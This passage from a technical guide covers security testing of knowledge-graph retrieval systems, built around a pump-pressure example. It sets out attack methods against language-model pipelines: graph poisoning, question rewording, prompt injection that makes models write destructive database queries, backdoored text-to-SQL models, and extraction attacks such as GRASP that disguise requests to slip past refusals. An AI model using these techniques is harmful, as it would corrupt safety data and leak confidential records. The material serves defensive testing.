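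RoG's large loss comes mainly from added wrong answers. Its precision fell from 74.0% to 34.2%, but its recall fell only from 76.1% to 63.9%, and its output still included at least one correct answer for 75.6% of the questions. The share of questions with exactly the right set of answers fell from 45.8% to 8.9%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as corrupting about 81% of the questions RoG had answered correctly, but by this measure one extra item makes a whole answer wrong.

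For the pump, this difference affects safety. An engineer who reads "6, 10 or 16 bar" will probably check the manual, but may not if the answer is just "16 bar". The tester should therefore record whether the system gives the false value alone or alongside the true one.

Zhao and colleagues also examined retrieval in RoG and SubgraphRAG to see where the attack succeeded. The systems retrieved at least one false triple for more than 90% of questions. The answering model filtered out more of the false triples than retrieval did. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a false answer for only about half of the questions for which it had retrieved one.

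To compare answering models, the researchers kept RoG's retrieved triples the same and changed only the model that read them.

| Answering model | F1 before | F1 after attack | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 41.0 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 54.2 | 32.0 | 22.2 | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.5 | 36.2 | 20.3 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 24.0 | 39% |
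| RoG's own model | 70.3 | 38.1 | 32.3 | 46% |

The paper concludes that models with stronger graph reasoning are also more easily misled. In points lost, that is roughly what the table shows. The relative losses show no such trend, since Llama 2-7B had the lowest score before the attack and lost almost as large a share as RoG's own model. A model that gets more right from the graph has more to lose when the graph is false. RoG's own model also still had the highest score after the attack, so replacing it with a weaker one would not have produced better answers. (A model that ignores the graph would lose nothing in this test, but that is a fault of another kind.)

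All six models are old as of late 2026, so a team should repeat the comparison with its own model, using the same retrieved triples each time.

### Why GCR lost less than RoG

RoG and GCR both use a graph-trained model and retrieve paths, but RoG lost 46% of its F1 and GCR only 10%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the final step explains the difference. RoG's graph-trained model writes the answer, while GCR's only generates candidates. A general-purpose model then chooses among them and may detect false ones.

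Their own results count against this as the main explanation. GCR used GPT-3.5 for the final choice. RoG still lost 36% when it also used GPT-3.5 to write its answers, and SubgraphRAG, which used GPT-3.5 too, lost 25%. The three systems differ widely even with the same answering model, so much of the difference must come from what each one retrieves and passes on.

The attack's design could also have put RoG at a disadvantage. The researchers took their relation paths from RoG's own model, which is publicly available, so they placed the false triples where RoG was likely to retrieve them. GCR uses a different model to pick its paths, and some of the false paths may never have reached GPT-3.5. This is a guess, because the retrieval measurements cover only RoG and SubgraphRAG.

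An outsider wouldn't have a company's privately trained path model, but Zhao and colleagues still call the attack black-box because the attacker never sees the deployed system at work. A tester should run the attack once with paths from the system's own model, as a worst case, and once with paths from an unrelated model. If the second run does much less damage, keeping the path model private offers some protection. Comparing systems fairly also requires counting the false triples that each retriever returns.

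### Rewording the question

A KG-RAG retriever usually starts by matching names in the question to nodes in the graph, a step called entity linking. If an engineer asks about "the north plant" and the graph lists it only as "Site A", the search has no starting node. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, a 2026 paper on systems that search a graph with a neural network, traces failures from this step to the answer.

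Tang and colleagues tested question-rewording attacks on graphs derived from text, mainly using a system called KG²RAG. The system first retrieves the ten text chunks closest to the question, called seed chunks. It then collects the triples extracted from them, follows links to further chunks, and gives the model the ten best chunks. The attack rewords the question to make the original seed chunks rank lower.

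In the version that needs least access, the attacker sees only the ranking. They replace one word with a synonym, search again, and keep the change if it lowers this score:

L = (1/K) × Σ wᵢ × (K − rᵢ + 1)

K is the number of seed chunks, rᵢ is chunk i's new rank, and wᵢ is a weight proportional to 2^(K − old rank + 1) − 1. With three chunks, the weights are in the ratio 7 : 3 : 1. Chunks that have dropped out of the top K count as zero.

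Suppose a search for the pressure limit ranks the site file first, the pump manual second and an old invoice third. Leaving out constants, the starting score is 7 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 28. After a synonym swap, the manual is first, the site file is third and the invoice has dropped out. The score falls to 3 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 16, so the attacker keeps the swap. With ten chunks, the top one has about half the total weight, so the attack concentrates on moving it.

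A stronger attacker has the retriever's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how each replacement would change the ranking. This attacker can choose from the retriever's whole vocabulary instead of a list of synonyms. All three retrievers in the study are openly available, so an attacker who learns that a company uses one of them could download the weights. In both versions of the attack, the attacker makes at most five replacements, and the new question must have an embedding similarity of at least 0.8 to the original.

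The third attacker uses the gradient-based question and also deletes links from the graph. The table averages results over three datasets and three retrievers. LLaMA3-8B extracts the triples and answers the questions. Answer F1 measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. Supporting-fact F1 compares the sentences the system retrieved with those marked in the dataset as necessary.

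| Attack | Answer F1 | Further loss | Supporting-fact F1 | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | | 36.6 | |
| Rewording with rank feedback | 19.8 | 11.0 | 33.2 | 3.4 |
| Rewording with gradients | 14.7 | 5.1 | 32.8 | 0.4 |
| Gradients and deleted links | 13.9 | 0.8 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

The system was weak even without an attack, with an answer F1 of only about 13 on one of the three datasets. With Qwen3-8B-Base in place of LLaMA3-8B, the strongest attack caused a similar drop in the average answer score, from 36.4 to 14.1.

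Rewording the questions lowered answer scores much more than it lowered scores for the retrieved evidence. In one setting, synonym swaps left supporting-fact F1 almost unchanged (38.3 before, 37.9 after), but answers still got worse. This is probably because the answering model also read the altered question. A tester can check this by using the altered question for the search but giving the model the original. If the answers recover, the rewording mainly affected how the model answered. If they don't, the problem is in retrieval.

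The similarity limit doesn't guarantee that an altered question keeps its meaning. Replacing "maximum" with "minimum" might well pass, and a system that then correctly gave the minimum pressure would be marked wrong. Somebody has to read the altered questions before scoring the answers.

A test should include the team's shared question templates, since one bad phrase there would affect everyone who uses them.

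### Deleting links

The third attacker in the study by Tang and colleagues deletes 5% of the triples that the system has gathered for a question, starting with bridge triples. A bridge triple joins two entities that are each central to a document. In the pump example, (Site A, uses, Pump P4) connects the site file to the pump manual. Without it, a search that follows links from Site A doesn't reach the pump's limit, although both documents are still in the store.

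Deleting bridges lowered answer F1 by only a further 0.8 points, about 5% of the total loss of 16.9, but it lowered supporting-fact F1 by 1.9 points, a third of the total loss of 5.7. Supporting-fact scores fell in every combination of dataset, retriever and model, while the answer score rose slightly in one, from 5.1 to 5.5. Deletion may have had little effect on answers because the rewording had already ruined many of those that depended on the deleted links.

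Tests of deletion alone support this to some extent. On HotpotQA with the BGE retriever, deletion lowered answer F1 from 55.8 to 52.8. It reduced supporting-fact F1 by 6.6 points after synonym swaps, compared with 1.3 points when the question was unchanged. Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph can often recover evidence after a mild change to the question, and that cutting bridges removes the routes for doing so. Deleting the same number of triples at random left the average answer score at 30.8. Testers should therefore choose which links to delete, and try each deletion with both the original question and a reworded one.

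These results come from graphs built from text. Zhao and colleagues left deletion from curated graphs for later work, so the closest evidence comes from research on graphs with missing facts. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) randomly deletes triples from the correct paths for WebQSP and CWQ questions. After these deletions, simple systems that turn the question into a formal query fail almost every time.

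Other systems try to fill the gaps. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) uses link prediction, which guesses missing connections from the rest of the graph. On WebQSP, its top answer was correct for 83.7% of questions with the complete graph and 72.3% with the sparser of two incomplete versions. Guessing is useful for general knowledge, but a system that guessed Pump P4's limit from similar pumps could give a dangerous figure. If the store doesn't contain the true limit, the safe answer is to say so.

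*MissDiag* (2026) found that removing evidence next to the answer did the most consistent harm, while removing other context could make no difference or even help. For Site A, the first triple to delete in a test is therefore (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 6 bar). The paper also warns that a drop in score can combine the effects of the missing evidence, the system's response to it and the scoring method. A tester should therefore record separately whether the system refused, guessed or reported another pump's limit.

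None of these experiments combines deletion with insertion, as an attacker would by overwriting 6 bar with 16 bar. Zhao and colleagues always left the true triple in place, so their results may understate what such an attacker could do.

### Six tests for Pump P4

The maintenance team can try all of these changes on a copy of its graph, restoring the copy to its original state after each test. Suppose the graph also has a Pump P9, which isn't at Site A and whose correct limit is 16 bar.

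| Change | What the retriever returns if the change takes effect | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 16 bar) | Both limits for P4 | The two values conflict |
| Add (Site A, uses, Pump P9) | Both pumps and their limits | Each pump's limit, given separately |
| Delete (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 6 bar) | The pump but no limit | The store has no limit for P4 |
| Delete (Site A, uses, Pump P4) | No pump for Site A | The store doesn't show which pump the site uses |
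| Replace P4's 6 bar with 16 bar | Only the false limit | None is possible from the current triples alone |
| Ask for the "highest safe pressure" | Fewer of the right triples, or none | 6 bar, or a request to rephrase |

Before changing anything, the team should ask the original question several times to see how much the answer varies. As a control, it should also make random edits, equal in number to the chosen ones. If the random edits do as much damage, the system is fragile to edits in general, and the test has shown little about the attack.

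In the second test, every fact about Pump P9 is true and only the link to Site A is false. A check of pressure limits against data sheets would pass both pumps. To find the error, the team needs a record of what is installed at the site.

The fifth test needs evidence from outside the current graph. If the graph keeps an edit history, the team can look there for the old value and the account that changed it. If it doesn't, only the data sheet or another copy of the graph will show that the limit used to be 6 bar.

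## Testing what users can make the model query, change or reveal

An attacker can sometimes change a graph without having permission to edit it. When a language model writes the database queries and the software runs them, anyone who can ask a question may be able to trigger an edit. They may also be able to read facts meant for other people, either with one query or by piecing together the answers to many ordinary-looking questions.

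### Why escaping doesn't protect a generated query

In an ordinary web application, a programmer writes each query in advance and leaves a gap for the user's input, such as the name of a site. In classic SQL injection, the user types a quotation mark to close the gap early, followed by a command, which the database runs. Programmers prevent this by escaping the input, which means marking special characters so the database treats them as plain text. A safer method is to use a prepared statement, which sends the query and the input to the database separately.

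Both methods rely on a fixed query with a gap in it, but a model that translates questions writes the whole query, and the user's words can affect any part of it. "Set the limit for Pump P4 to 16 bar" contains nothing to escape, but if the model translates it into a valid command, the database runs it. SQL can do more than answer questions, as Liu and Xu point out. It can also create tables, change data and set security rules.

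*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a chatbot built with LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. LangChain gives the model a template to complete, extracts the SQL from the completed text and runs it. The chatbot's database account could access every table and run any type of statement, so an outside user with access only to the chat window could in effect do the same.

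A tester can measure this exposure without having to find a prompt that tricks the model. They log in to a copy of the database with the application's account and try to change the limit for Pump P4. If the database accepts the change, only the model's behaviour and any checks the application makes on the model's queries protect the data. The result still holds if the team switches to another model.

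### CVE-2024-8309 in LangChain

GraphCypherQAChain is a LangChain component that answers questions from a graph database. A model writes a Cypher query, the component runs it, and a model turns the result into an answer. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail*, published in October 2024, describes a flaw in this component. According to the entry, an attacker could use prompt injection, meaning text that redirects a model from its intended task, to create, change or delete nodes and relationships. The attacker could also extract sensitive data, read the data of other customers who shared the database, or delete all the data.

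The entry classifies this as SQL injection, although the component writes Cypher. It also lists a broader category, for software that fails to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. The broader category fits better, because the danger is in what the model writes. But it still implies that special characters cause the harm, when an ordinary, correctly written Cypher command can delete a pump from the graph.

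The public records differ on which versions have the flaw. NVD lists only version 0.2.5. MITRE's *SQL Injection in langchain-ai/langchain* (2024), the official record, marks every version before 0.3.0 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists versions from 0.2.5 to 0.2.16. A scanner that relies on the OSV list could therefore pass version 0.2.4, which the official record marks as affected.

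The records link to a patch, but changing the library cannot remove rights that the operator has given to the database account. After upgrading, a team should still log in with that account and try the forbidden changes.

### Why the severity ratings differ

NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD, gave this flaw 9.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The reporting body, the bug-bounty platform huntr.dev, gave it 4.9. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* also gives 4.9 and rates the impact as low.

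| | NIST | huntr.dev and Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can work from | Anywhere on the network | Only the local system |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Account or victim's help needed | No | No |
| Loss of secrecy, accuracy and availability | High for all three | Low for all three |
| Score | 9.8 | 4.9 |

For a flaw of this kind, CVSS adds a value for damage to a value for ease of attack and rounds up. NIST's ratings give 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, and the other set gives 3.37 + 1.44 = 4.81. About half of the gap comes from different assumptions about damage, and the rest from different assumptions about access.

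Red Hat gives two reasons for its low rating. The first is that LangChain's documentation tells developers to restrict the database account's permissions, which supports the rating only if developers followed that advice. The second is that an attack requires an endpoint that accepts input from users, but this hardly limits the risk, because a question-answering system has to accept questions. In October 2024 the US cyber-security agency CISA added its own assessment to MITRE's record. CISA noted a proof of concept, described the attack as not automatable and rated its technical impact as partial.

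The scores are for different installations, so a team should work out its own. If the maintenance team's staff log in with ordinary accounts and the chat system has full rights over the database, the CVSS formula gives a score of 8.8, with NIST's other assumptions unchanged. If the system's account has full read access but no write access, the score drops to 6.5, assuming nobody can overload the database.

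### Earlier attacks on text-to-SQL products

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models*, attacked six commercial products: Baidu's dialogue platform BAIDU-UNIT, ChatGPT (as of February 2023), and four smaller tools that translate questions into SQL. In most of their attacks, they put a piece of SQL in place of a name in the question, and the model copied it into the query. They got harmful SQL from all six products. Only Baidu's product ran the queries itself, so the researchers ran the output of the other five on their own database.

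The Baidu test is still instructive because the product already had several protections.

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| A read-only database | Made tampering difficult, but not disclosure or overload |
| Blocking answers that contained system details | The researchers inferred the details from other answers |
| Removing suspicious symbols from questions | They put the SQL in a table cell, which the software didn't clean |

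The researchers could do the last of these because Baidu lets customers upload their own tables. A knowledge store has the same weakness if the query writer receives stored names as input. A false entity name in an imported triple could then affect a query even if the software cleans every question. A tester can check for this by giving an invented pump a harmless but unusual name and looking for that name in the database's query log.

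The researchers got round the blocked answers with a technique called blind injection. They made each query return every row if a guess was right and no rows if it was wrong, which let them work out the database user's name one character at a time. The same method works in plain English. Suppose a system won't state Supplier B's price for Pump P4 but will list pumps that cost more than a given amount. If the price is a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,024, ten questions are enough to find it, because each one halves the remaining range. Testers should therefore check both whether users can read a hidden fact and whether they can filter by it.

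The researchers also sent Baidu a query designed to keep the database busy. The service stopped with an error message, and one server node appeared to remain unavailable afterwards.

The model in another product, AI2sql, responded to a malformed question by adding an always-true condition to the query. Such conditions are common in injection attacks, but this one appeared in neither the question nor the table, so no filter on the input could have anticipated it. The resulting query wasn't valid SQL and could do no harm, but a check on the finished query would have caught the condition.

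Peng and colleagues also planted backdoors in four open-source models, two versions of BART and two of T5. They trained the models on 7,000 ordinary questions and 420 added examples that paired three trigger sentences with harmful SQL. They then tried each trigger on 20 databases that the models hadn't seen in training, and all 60 attempts with each model produced the planted command. Accuracy on normal questions never fell by more than one percentage point, and sometimes rose slightly.

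These models have at most 3 billion parameters and are much older than anything a team is likely to deploy in late 2026. The triggers were also whole sentences, the simplest kind of backdoor, so a 100% success rate with them is little evidence of how well subtler ones would work. Even so, a normal accuracy test won't find a command that appears only after a sentence nobody thinks to try. A team that gets its query writer from an outside supplier can use database permissions to limit what a planted command would do, because they apply equally whether the command comes from a backdoor, an attacker's question or a mistake.

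### Rebuilding a graph from its answers

A system with a perfectly safe query writer can still reveal the contents of its store through its answers. In a KG-RAG or GraphRAG system, a user can ask the model to repeat the entities and relations in its prompt. The user can then copy the graph by asking about one entity after another.

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built graphs from 5,000 corporate emails and 5,000 medical conversations. They sent 250 questions per test, each with a topic to steer the search and a request for the retrieved entities and relations. With Microsoft GraphRAG and the model Qwen-Turbo, the answers repeated up to 74% of the relations retrieved from the email graph, compared with 6% for plain RAG.

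This figure is a share of the items the searches returned, not of the whole graph. In the targeted attack on the medical graph, 50 questions revealed about 5% of all entities and 250 revealed just over 27%, because later searches often returned the same items again. Reports of leakage often give the share of returned items, but an owner worried about somebody copying the whole graph needs to know the share of the graph revealed.

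The wording of the request made a large difference. In the targeted medical test, a general request to repeat the context revealed less than 1% of the retrieved entities, while a request for complete descriptions revealed 69%. A tester therefore learns very little from trying one blunt request and getting a summary in reply.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, tested a better-protected system, whose instructions told the model not to reveal retrieved text or the structure of the graph. Most earlier attack prompts then met with refusals almost every time. The researchers' own attack, GRASP, avoids this by presenting the request as a routine data-processing job. It has three parts:

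- It asks about one named entity and requests only the relations that involve it.
- It asks for a record number with each relation, which discourages the model from mixing up the ends of different relations. Without the numbers, the share of reported relations that were real fell from 65% to 34%.
- It changes the wording from one question to the next, steering towards kinds of relation that earlier answers didn't contain.

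With at most ten questions per entity, the attack recovered the relations involving 50 entities in the email graph with an F1 of 65.6 when GPT-4o-mini answered and 82.9 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. With three questions per entity, the F1 for GPT-4o-mini was still 63.2. In a further test, the attacker knew no names in advance. It used 29 general questions to obtain 700 real entity names and 79 false ones, and attacking those candidates gave an F1 of 54.9.

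GRASP did better against the newer GPT-5 mini than against GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-5 mini refused or reworded the older attacks so consistently that those attacks recovered almost no relations with the right type. Song and colleagues suggest that more capable models carry out GRASP's disguised task more accurately.

In *GraphSteal*, Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to copy whole graphs. The attacker works outwards in layers, asking about one entity, noting its neighbours, then asking about each neighbour and repeating this for every new entity. In the pump example, a question about Site A reveals Pump P4, a question about Pump P4 reveals its seal, and a question about the seal reveals the supplier.

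| Study | Questions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 250 for the whole medical graph | Just over 27% of entities |
| Song and colleagues | Up to 10 per entity | F1 of 51 to 83 for the relations around each entity |
| Gu and colleagues | Neighbours of each newly found entity in turn | 89% to 96% of entities overall, but about 63% in graphs of more than 5,000 |

The headline result of *GraphSteal*, recovering over 90% of a graph, comes from tests on pieces of larger graphs. Most of these pieces had no more than 5,000 entities. Recovery was worse in large graphs, partly because some entities had too many neighbours to fit in the prompt. For a graph of 5,000 entities, the method could also need thousands of questions, and a company would have a good chance of noticing them. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)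 tested an attacker that adapts its questions but can ask only a fixed number, and concluded that current systems are highly vulnerable even under strict query limits.

Song and colleagues' attack needs far fewer questions because it targets one entity at a time. It is probably the more realistic threat to the maintenance team, since a contractor who wants to know Supplier B's prices doesn't need the rest of the graph.

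Retrieval limits what an attacker can learn. Every attack missed the same 191 of the 634 relations around Song and colleagues' 50 entities, mostly because those relations rarely ranked high enough to reach the prompt. This protection is unreliable, since the ranking wasn't designed to keep anything secret and might place the facts an owner most wants to protect near the top.

### Defences against repeated questioning

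Song and colleagues tried a wide range of defences on the email graph with GPT-4o-mini. A lower F1 means that the attacker learned less.

| Defence | Attacker's F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1 |
| Instructions not to reveal the graph | 65.6 |
| Limits on the rate and repetition of questions | 65.2 |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial filter | 47.1 |
| Dropping retrieved facts that are less similar to the question | 42.9 |
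| Masking names, email addresses and account names | 40.5 |
| False columns in the retrieved data | 14.5 |

The rate limit allowed ten questions a minute, as many as the attack needs for one entity. Bedrock blocked 61% of the attacker's questions, but the answers to the rest still revealed a lot.

The last defence adds columns with wrong entity names to the retrieved table and tells the model to ignore them in ordinary answers. When an attacker asks for a list of entities, the model tends to copy the wrong ones. Ordinary answers got only slightly worse, but Song and colleagues measured this by word overlap with a reference answer. An answer that names Pump P9 instead of Pump P4 loses very little overlap, so a team with safety limits in its store would have to check separately that the false names never reach an engineer. An attacker who guesses which columns are real might get round the defence.

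Shortening the answers has a limited effect. Gu and colleagues found that reducing the maximum length from 200 to 100 tokens noticeably lowered recovery in large graphs, but had less effect in small ones. An attacker can also ask the system to continue.

All of these experiments count every recovered fact as a leak. In a real system, users are supposed to learn some of the facts. An engineer who asks about Pump P4, for example, should get its pressure limit. Before testing, the team should mark which facts each account may see and count only the others as leaks. If the retriever never selects a fact that the user's account is forbidden to see, the model has nothing to reveal, however the user phrases the request.

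### Comparing five controls on a Pump P4 query

Suppose a contractor who works for Supplier C has an account on the maintenance team's chat system. The database contains pumps, work orders and suppliers' prices. The contractor might try to raise Pump P4's pressure limit to 16 bar, read Supplier B's price for the pump, copy the equipment list a few rows at a time, or overload the database. A query that compares each of 100,000 work orders with every other could overload it by producing about 10 billion pairs.

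The team could use five kinds of control:

- A **read-only account** lets the application read data but not change it.
- **Row-level permissions** make the database hide some rows depending on who is asking.
- **Fixed query templates** are queries that developers write in advance. The model only picks one and fills in values.
- An **allowed list** names the commands, tables, columns and functions that a query may use. A parser, a program that breaks the query into its parts, checks it against the list before the database runs it.
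- **Result limits** cap the number of rows a query can return and the time it can take.

| Control | Changing P4's limit | Reading Supplier B's price | Overloading the database | Copying the equipment list | A legitimate request that suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | "Record that P4 passed its inspection" |
| Row-level permissions | Stops it if the rules also cover edits | Stops it | No effect | Stops it for hidden rows only | "What does a P4 cost on average?" |
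| Fixed templates | Stops it if no template makes changes | Stops it if no template uses prices | Stops it if every template runs quickly | Slows it down | "Which sites have a pump below 5 bar and an overdue service?" |
| Allowed list | Stops it if only reading is on the list | Stops it if the price column isn't on the list | Stops some harmful queries | No effect | "What did we pay for P4?", from the purchasing team |
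| Result limits | No effect | No effect | Stops it, with a time limit | Slows it down | "List all 600 pumps and their limits" |

The read-only account is easy to test and takes little effort, but it stops only one of the four attacks. It has to be set in the database, because if the prompt merely tells the model to write only read queries, another instruction may override it.

Row-level permissions are the only control in the table that can let the purchasing team see a price while hiding it from the contractor. They work only if the database receives the user's identity, so an application that uses one shared account has to pass on each user's identity from the login. The model mustn't supply that identity, because a user could then claim to work in purchasing. A less obvious drawback is that the database will answer the request for an average price using only the rows the user can see,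 and the answer may not indicate that any are missing.

Deciding who may see what can be hard in a graph built from text. If a community report in Microsoft GraphRAG combines a public manual with Supplier B's confidential price list, no single permission is right for it. The team would have to build separate graphs for different groups of users, or give each report the strictest permission of any document used to produce it.

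Fixed templates bring back the protection of an ordinary web application. For the question about Site A, the template could be the same SQL query as before, but with `s.site = ?` as the condition on the site. The software sends the site's name separately, and the database substitutes it for the question mark as plain text. Peng and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the model's output reaches the database only as data. With templates, users can ask only the questions that somebody has foreseen. Templates that write to a store need further checks. Zep, the agent memory whose developers wrote its Cypher queries in advance, would still store a false limit of 16 bar if the model extracted it from a chat message, because the template fixes the form of the query but not the value.

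An allowlist has to cover functions as well as commands. Peng and colleagues' overload attack used a built-in timing function inside a read-only query, so a rule that permits all read-only queries would have allowed it. Searching the query for forbidden words is a poor substitute for parsing it, because the search could block a harmless question about a part called "Drop Valve" and miss a harmful command that isn't among the forbidden words.

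The time limit matters more than the row limit because a database may have to compare all 10 billion pairs before it can return the first 50 rows.

None of the five controls checks whether a permitted query answers the question. The query that returns the highest limit at Site A instead of the lowest would pass all of them.

Software that repairs faulty queries can work against access controls. *CypherGuard* (2026) describes a layer that checks a model's Cypher queries and prompts the model to rewrite any that fail or return nothing. On a public set of test questions, it raised the share of queries with correct results from 63% to 89% with GPT-5.4 mini and from 72% to 95% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But an empty result is sometimes correct. If row-level permissions hide Supplier B's price from the contractor, the layer would treat the empty result as an error and prompt the model to try again.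 Permissions that cover every copy of the price would hide it from the second query too, but if they cover only the price table, the new query might find the figure in an old work order.

The tester can check for this with two accounts, one for the purchasing team and one for the contractor. From each account, the tester asks for Supplier B's price for Pump P4, then asks which pumps cost more than a given amount. After each question, the tester reads both the answer and the database's log, because a model can refuse to answer after the query has run, or say it made a change that the database rejected. If the log shows several queries for one of the contractor's questions, the tester checks whether the later ones searched tables that the first did not.

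## Testing whether answers depend on the stored knowledge

A system can do well in a poisoning test because the model answers from memory without using the store. In that case, neither false triples nor corrections change its answers. The engineer would get the right limit for Pump P4 today, but would still get the old limit after the manufacturer lowers it and the store is updated.

A system that joins a neural network to fixed rules can fail differently. The rules use every symbol they receive, but the network may have learned to attach the symbols to the wrong things. The network could confuse two pumps, and the system would still give correct limits as long as both pumps have the same limit. An ordinary accuracy test misses both faults, so the tester has to change stored facts and see whether the answers change with them.

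### Scrambled graphs in 2020

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, studied models that never read triples as text. BERT, an early language model, turned a question and a possible answer into a vector. A second network turned the related part of ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, into another vector, and a small classifier scored the answer from both. The researchers trained each model on the true graph, froze it, altered every edge and tested it again. They altered the graph in five ways:

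- swapping the relations of randomly chosen pairs of edges
- replacing relations with the least plausible ones
- rewiring edges to entities that weren't neighbours
- deleting all but ten edges
- letting a learned policy replace relations, with a choice limited to implausible ones and a reward for keeping the model's answers right

The table gives accuracy on two sets of commonsense questions for two models, RN and MHGRN.

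| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Edges rewired | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
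| Learned replacement | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

On OpenBookQA, the models with a graph scored about five or six points higher than the text-only model, but deleting almost the whole graph lowered their scores by at most 0.4 points. Little of the gain can therefore have come from facts the models looked up during the test. More than half of it remained even when the researchers replaced the graph's vector with zeros. Training with a graph may have improved the rest of the model, or the text-only model may have been a weak comparison.

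On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple alterations eliminated the gain, so the models did use the graph's contents there. The learned policy kept slightly more than half of the gain, but its reward depended on the correct answers. This shows that a search can find a nonsensical graph that still works, but not that any nonsensical graph would. In tests on two product recommenders, changing only the relations had almost no effect, while deleting the edges removed most or all of the benefit.

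### Measuring how much of the graph's meaning survived

To measure lost meaning, Raman and colleagues trained a model on the original graph to score how likely a triple is to belong there, from 0 to 1. They then averaged the scores of all triples in the altered graph. The original CommonsenseQA graph scored 0.94, and the versions altered by the learned policy scored about 0.32. The graph with only ten edges scored 0.93 because its few remaining triples were true and the measure can't detect missing facts.

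The researchers also used two measures of structure. One counts each entity's links. The other is the clustering coefficient, the share of an entity's neighbours that are linked to each other:

c = 2T / (k(k − 1))

Here k is the number of neighbours and T the number of linked pairs among them. If Pump P4 has four neighbours and three of the six possible pairs are linked, c is 0.5. For each measure, the researchers averaged over relation types, took the distance d between the old and new values for all entities, and computed similarity as 1 / (1 + d).

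The structural scores were close to zero on the commonsense graph, but d adds up differences over every entity, so a large graph can score near zero after modest changes. The paper also reports a link-count similarity of 0.006 after swapping relations, but by the printed formula it should stay close to 1, because swapping relations doesn't change how many links an entity has. The score for plausible triples is safer evidence that the graphs lost their meaning.

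Three people also rated the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily for 30 correctly answered questions from each set. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the true CommonsenseQA graph scored 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 for being relevant to the question. Paths from the altered graph scored 0.35 and 0.12. The raters agreed only slightly with each other, so small differences mean little. But a path that people find irrelevant is a poor explanation of an answer, even a correct one. A screen that highlights (Site A, uses, Pump P4) beside an answer may show only that the triple was present.

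### Whether language models use the triples they retrieve

Most current systems put triples in the prompt, but the model can answer from memory instead of using them. Running the model without the graph shows how many of its answers could come from memory. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports such runs for GPT-4o-mini, alongside results for ToG and PoG, two agents that use the same model to explore a graph step by step.

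| Question set | No graph | ToG | PoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebQuestions | 68.1% | 72.8% | 71.9% |
| GTSQA | 16.5% | 42.4% | 39.3% |

On WikiWebQuestions, the graph added less than five points, so a high score there is weak evidence that a system uses its store. GTSQA is more useful. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes how GTSQA was built. A model wrote questions that need a set number of triples, and each question was then checked with a formal query.

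Sun and colleagues distinguish between answers that are correct, answers the agent reached (the graph returned them at some point), and answers that are supported (they follow from the triples the agent retrieved). On GTSQA, PoG answered 39.3% of questions correctly but reached the correct answer for only 35.7%. At least 9% of its correct answers (3.6 of the 39.3 percentage points) therefore never appeared in anything the graph returned. The share may be higher, because PoG may have reached the answer to some questions it got wrong.

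PoG retrieved 25% of the triples needed to support the answers, and ToG retrieved 37%. Sun and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with a reward for each supporting triple it retrieved for the first time. It retrieved 59%, compared with 51% for the same agent trained without that reward, and its accuracy was 3.6 points higher. An agent can retrieve every supporting triple and still answer from memory, so even full coverage wouldn't prove that its answers depend on the stored knowledge.

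A system that depends on its store should decline to answer when the store lacks the fact. *Simple Is Effective* (2024), which introduced SubgraphRAG, reports how often the system declined. On WebQSP, it declined to answer 2% of the questions whose answers were in the graph and 19% of those whose answers weren't. On CWQ, the rates were 7% and 29%. Although SubgraphRAG was the cautious system in this comparison, it still answered most of the questions whose answers weren't in the graph.

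Deleting facts gives more direct evidence. *MissDiag* removed about 30% of the triples supplied with each question, starting with those nearest the answer. F1 fell by 10.3 to 21.3 points across 13 systems, so the triples clearly mattered. But Qwen2.5-14B, which read the triples directly, still scored 73.0, down from 90.0. The main comparison has no run without triples, so the remaining score could come from the surviving triples or from the model's memory.

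### When memory and the store disagree

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. The prompt can contradict what the model learned in training, parts of the prompt can contradict each other, or the model's knowledge can be inconsistent, so that its answers change with the wording. Putting a false triple for Pump P4 beside the true one creates a conflict within the prompt, since the model never learned the pump's limit. Testing whether memory overrides the store requires a fact that the model already knows.

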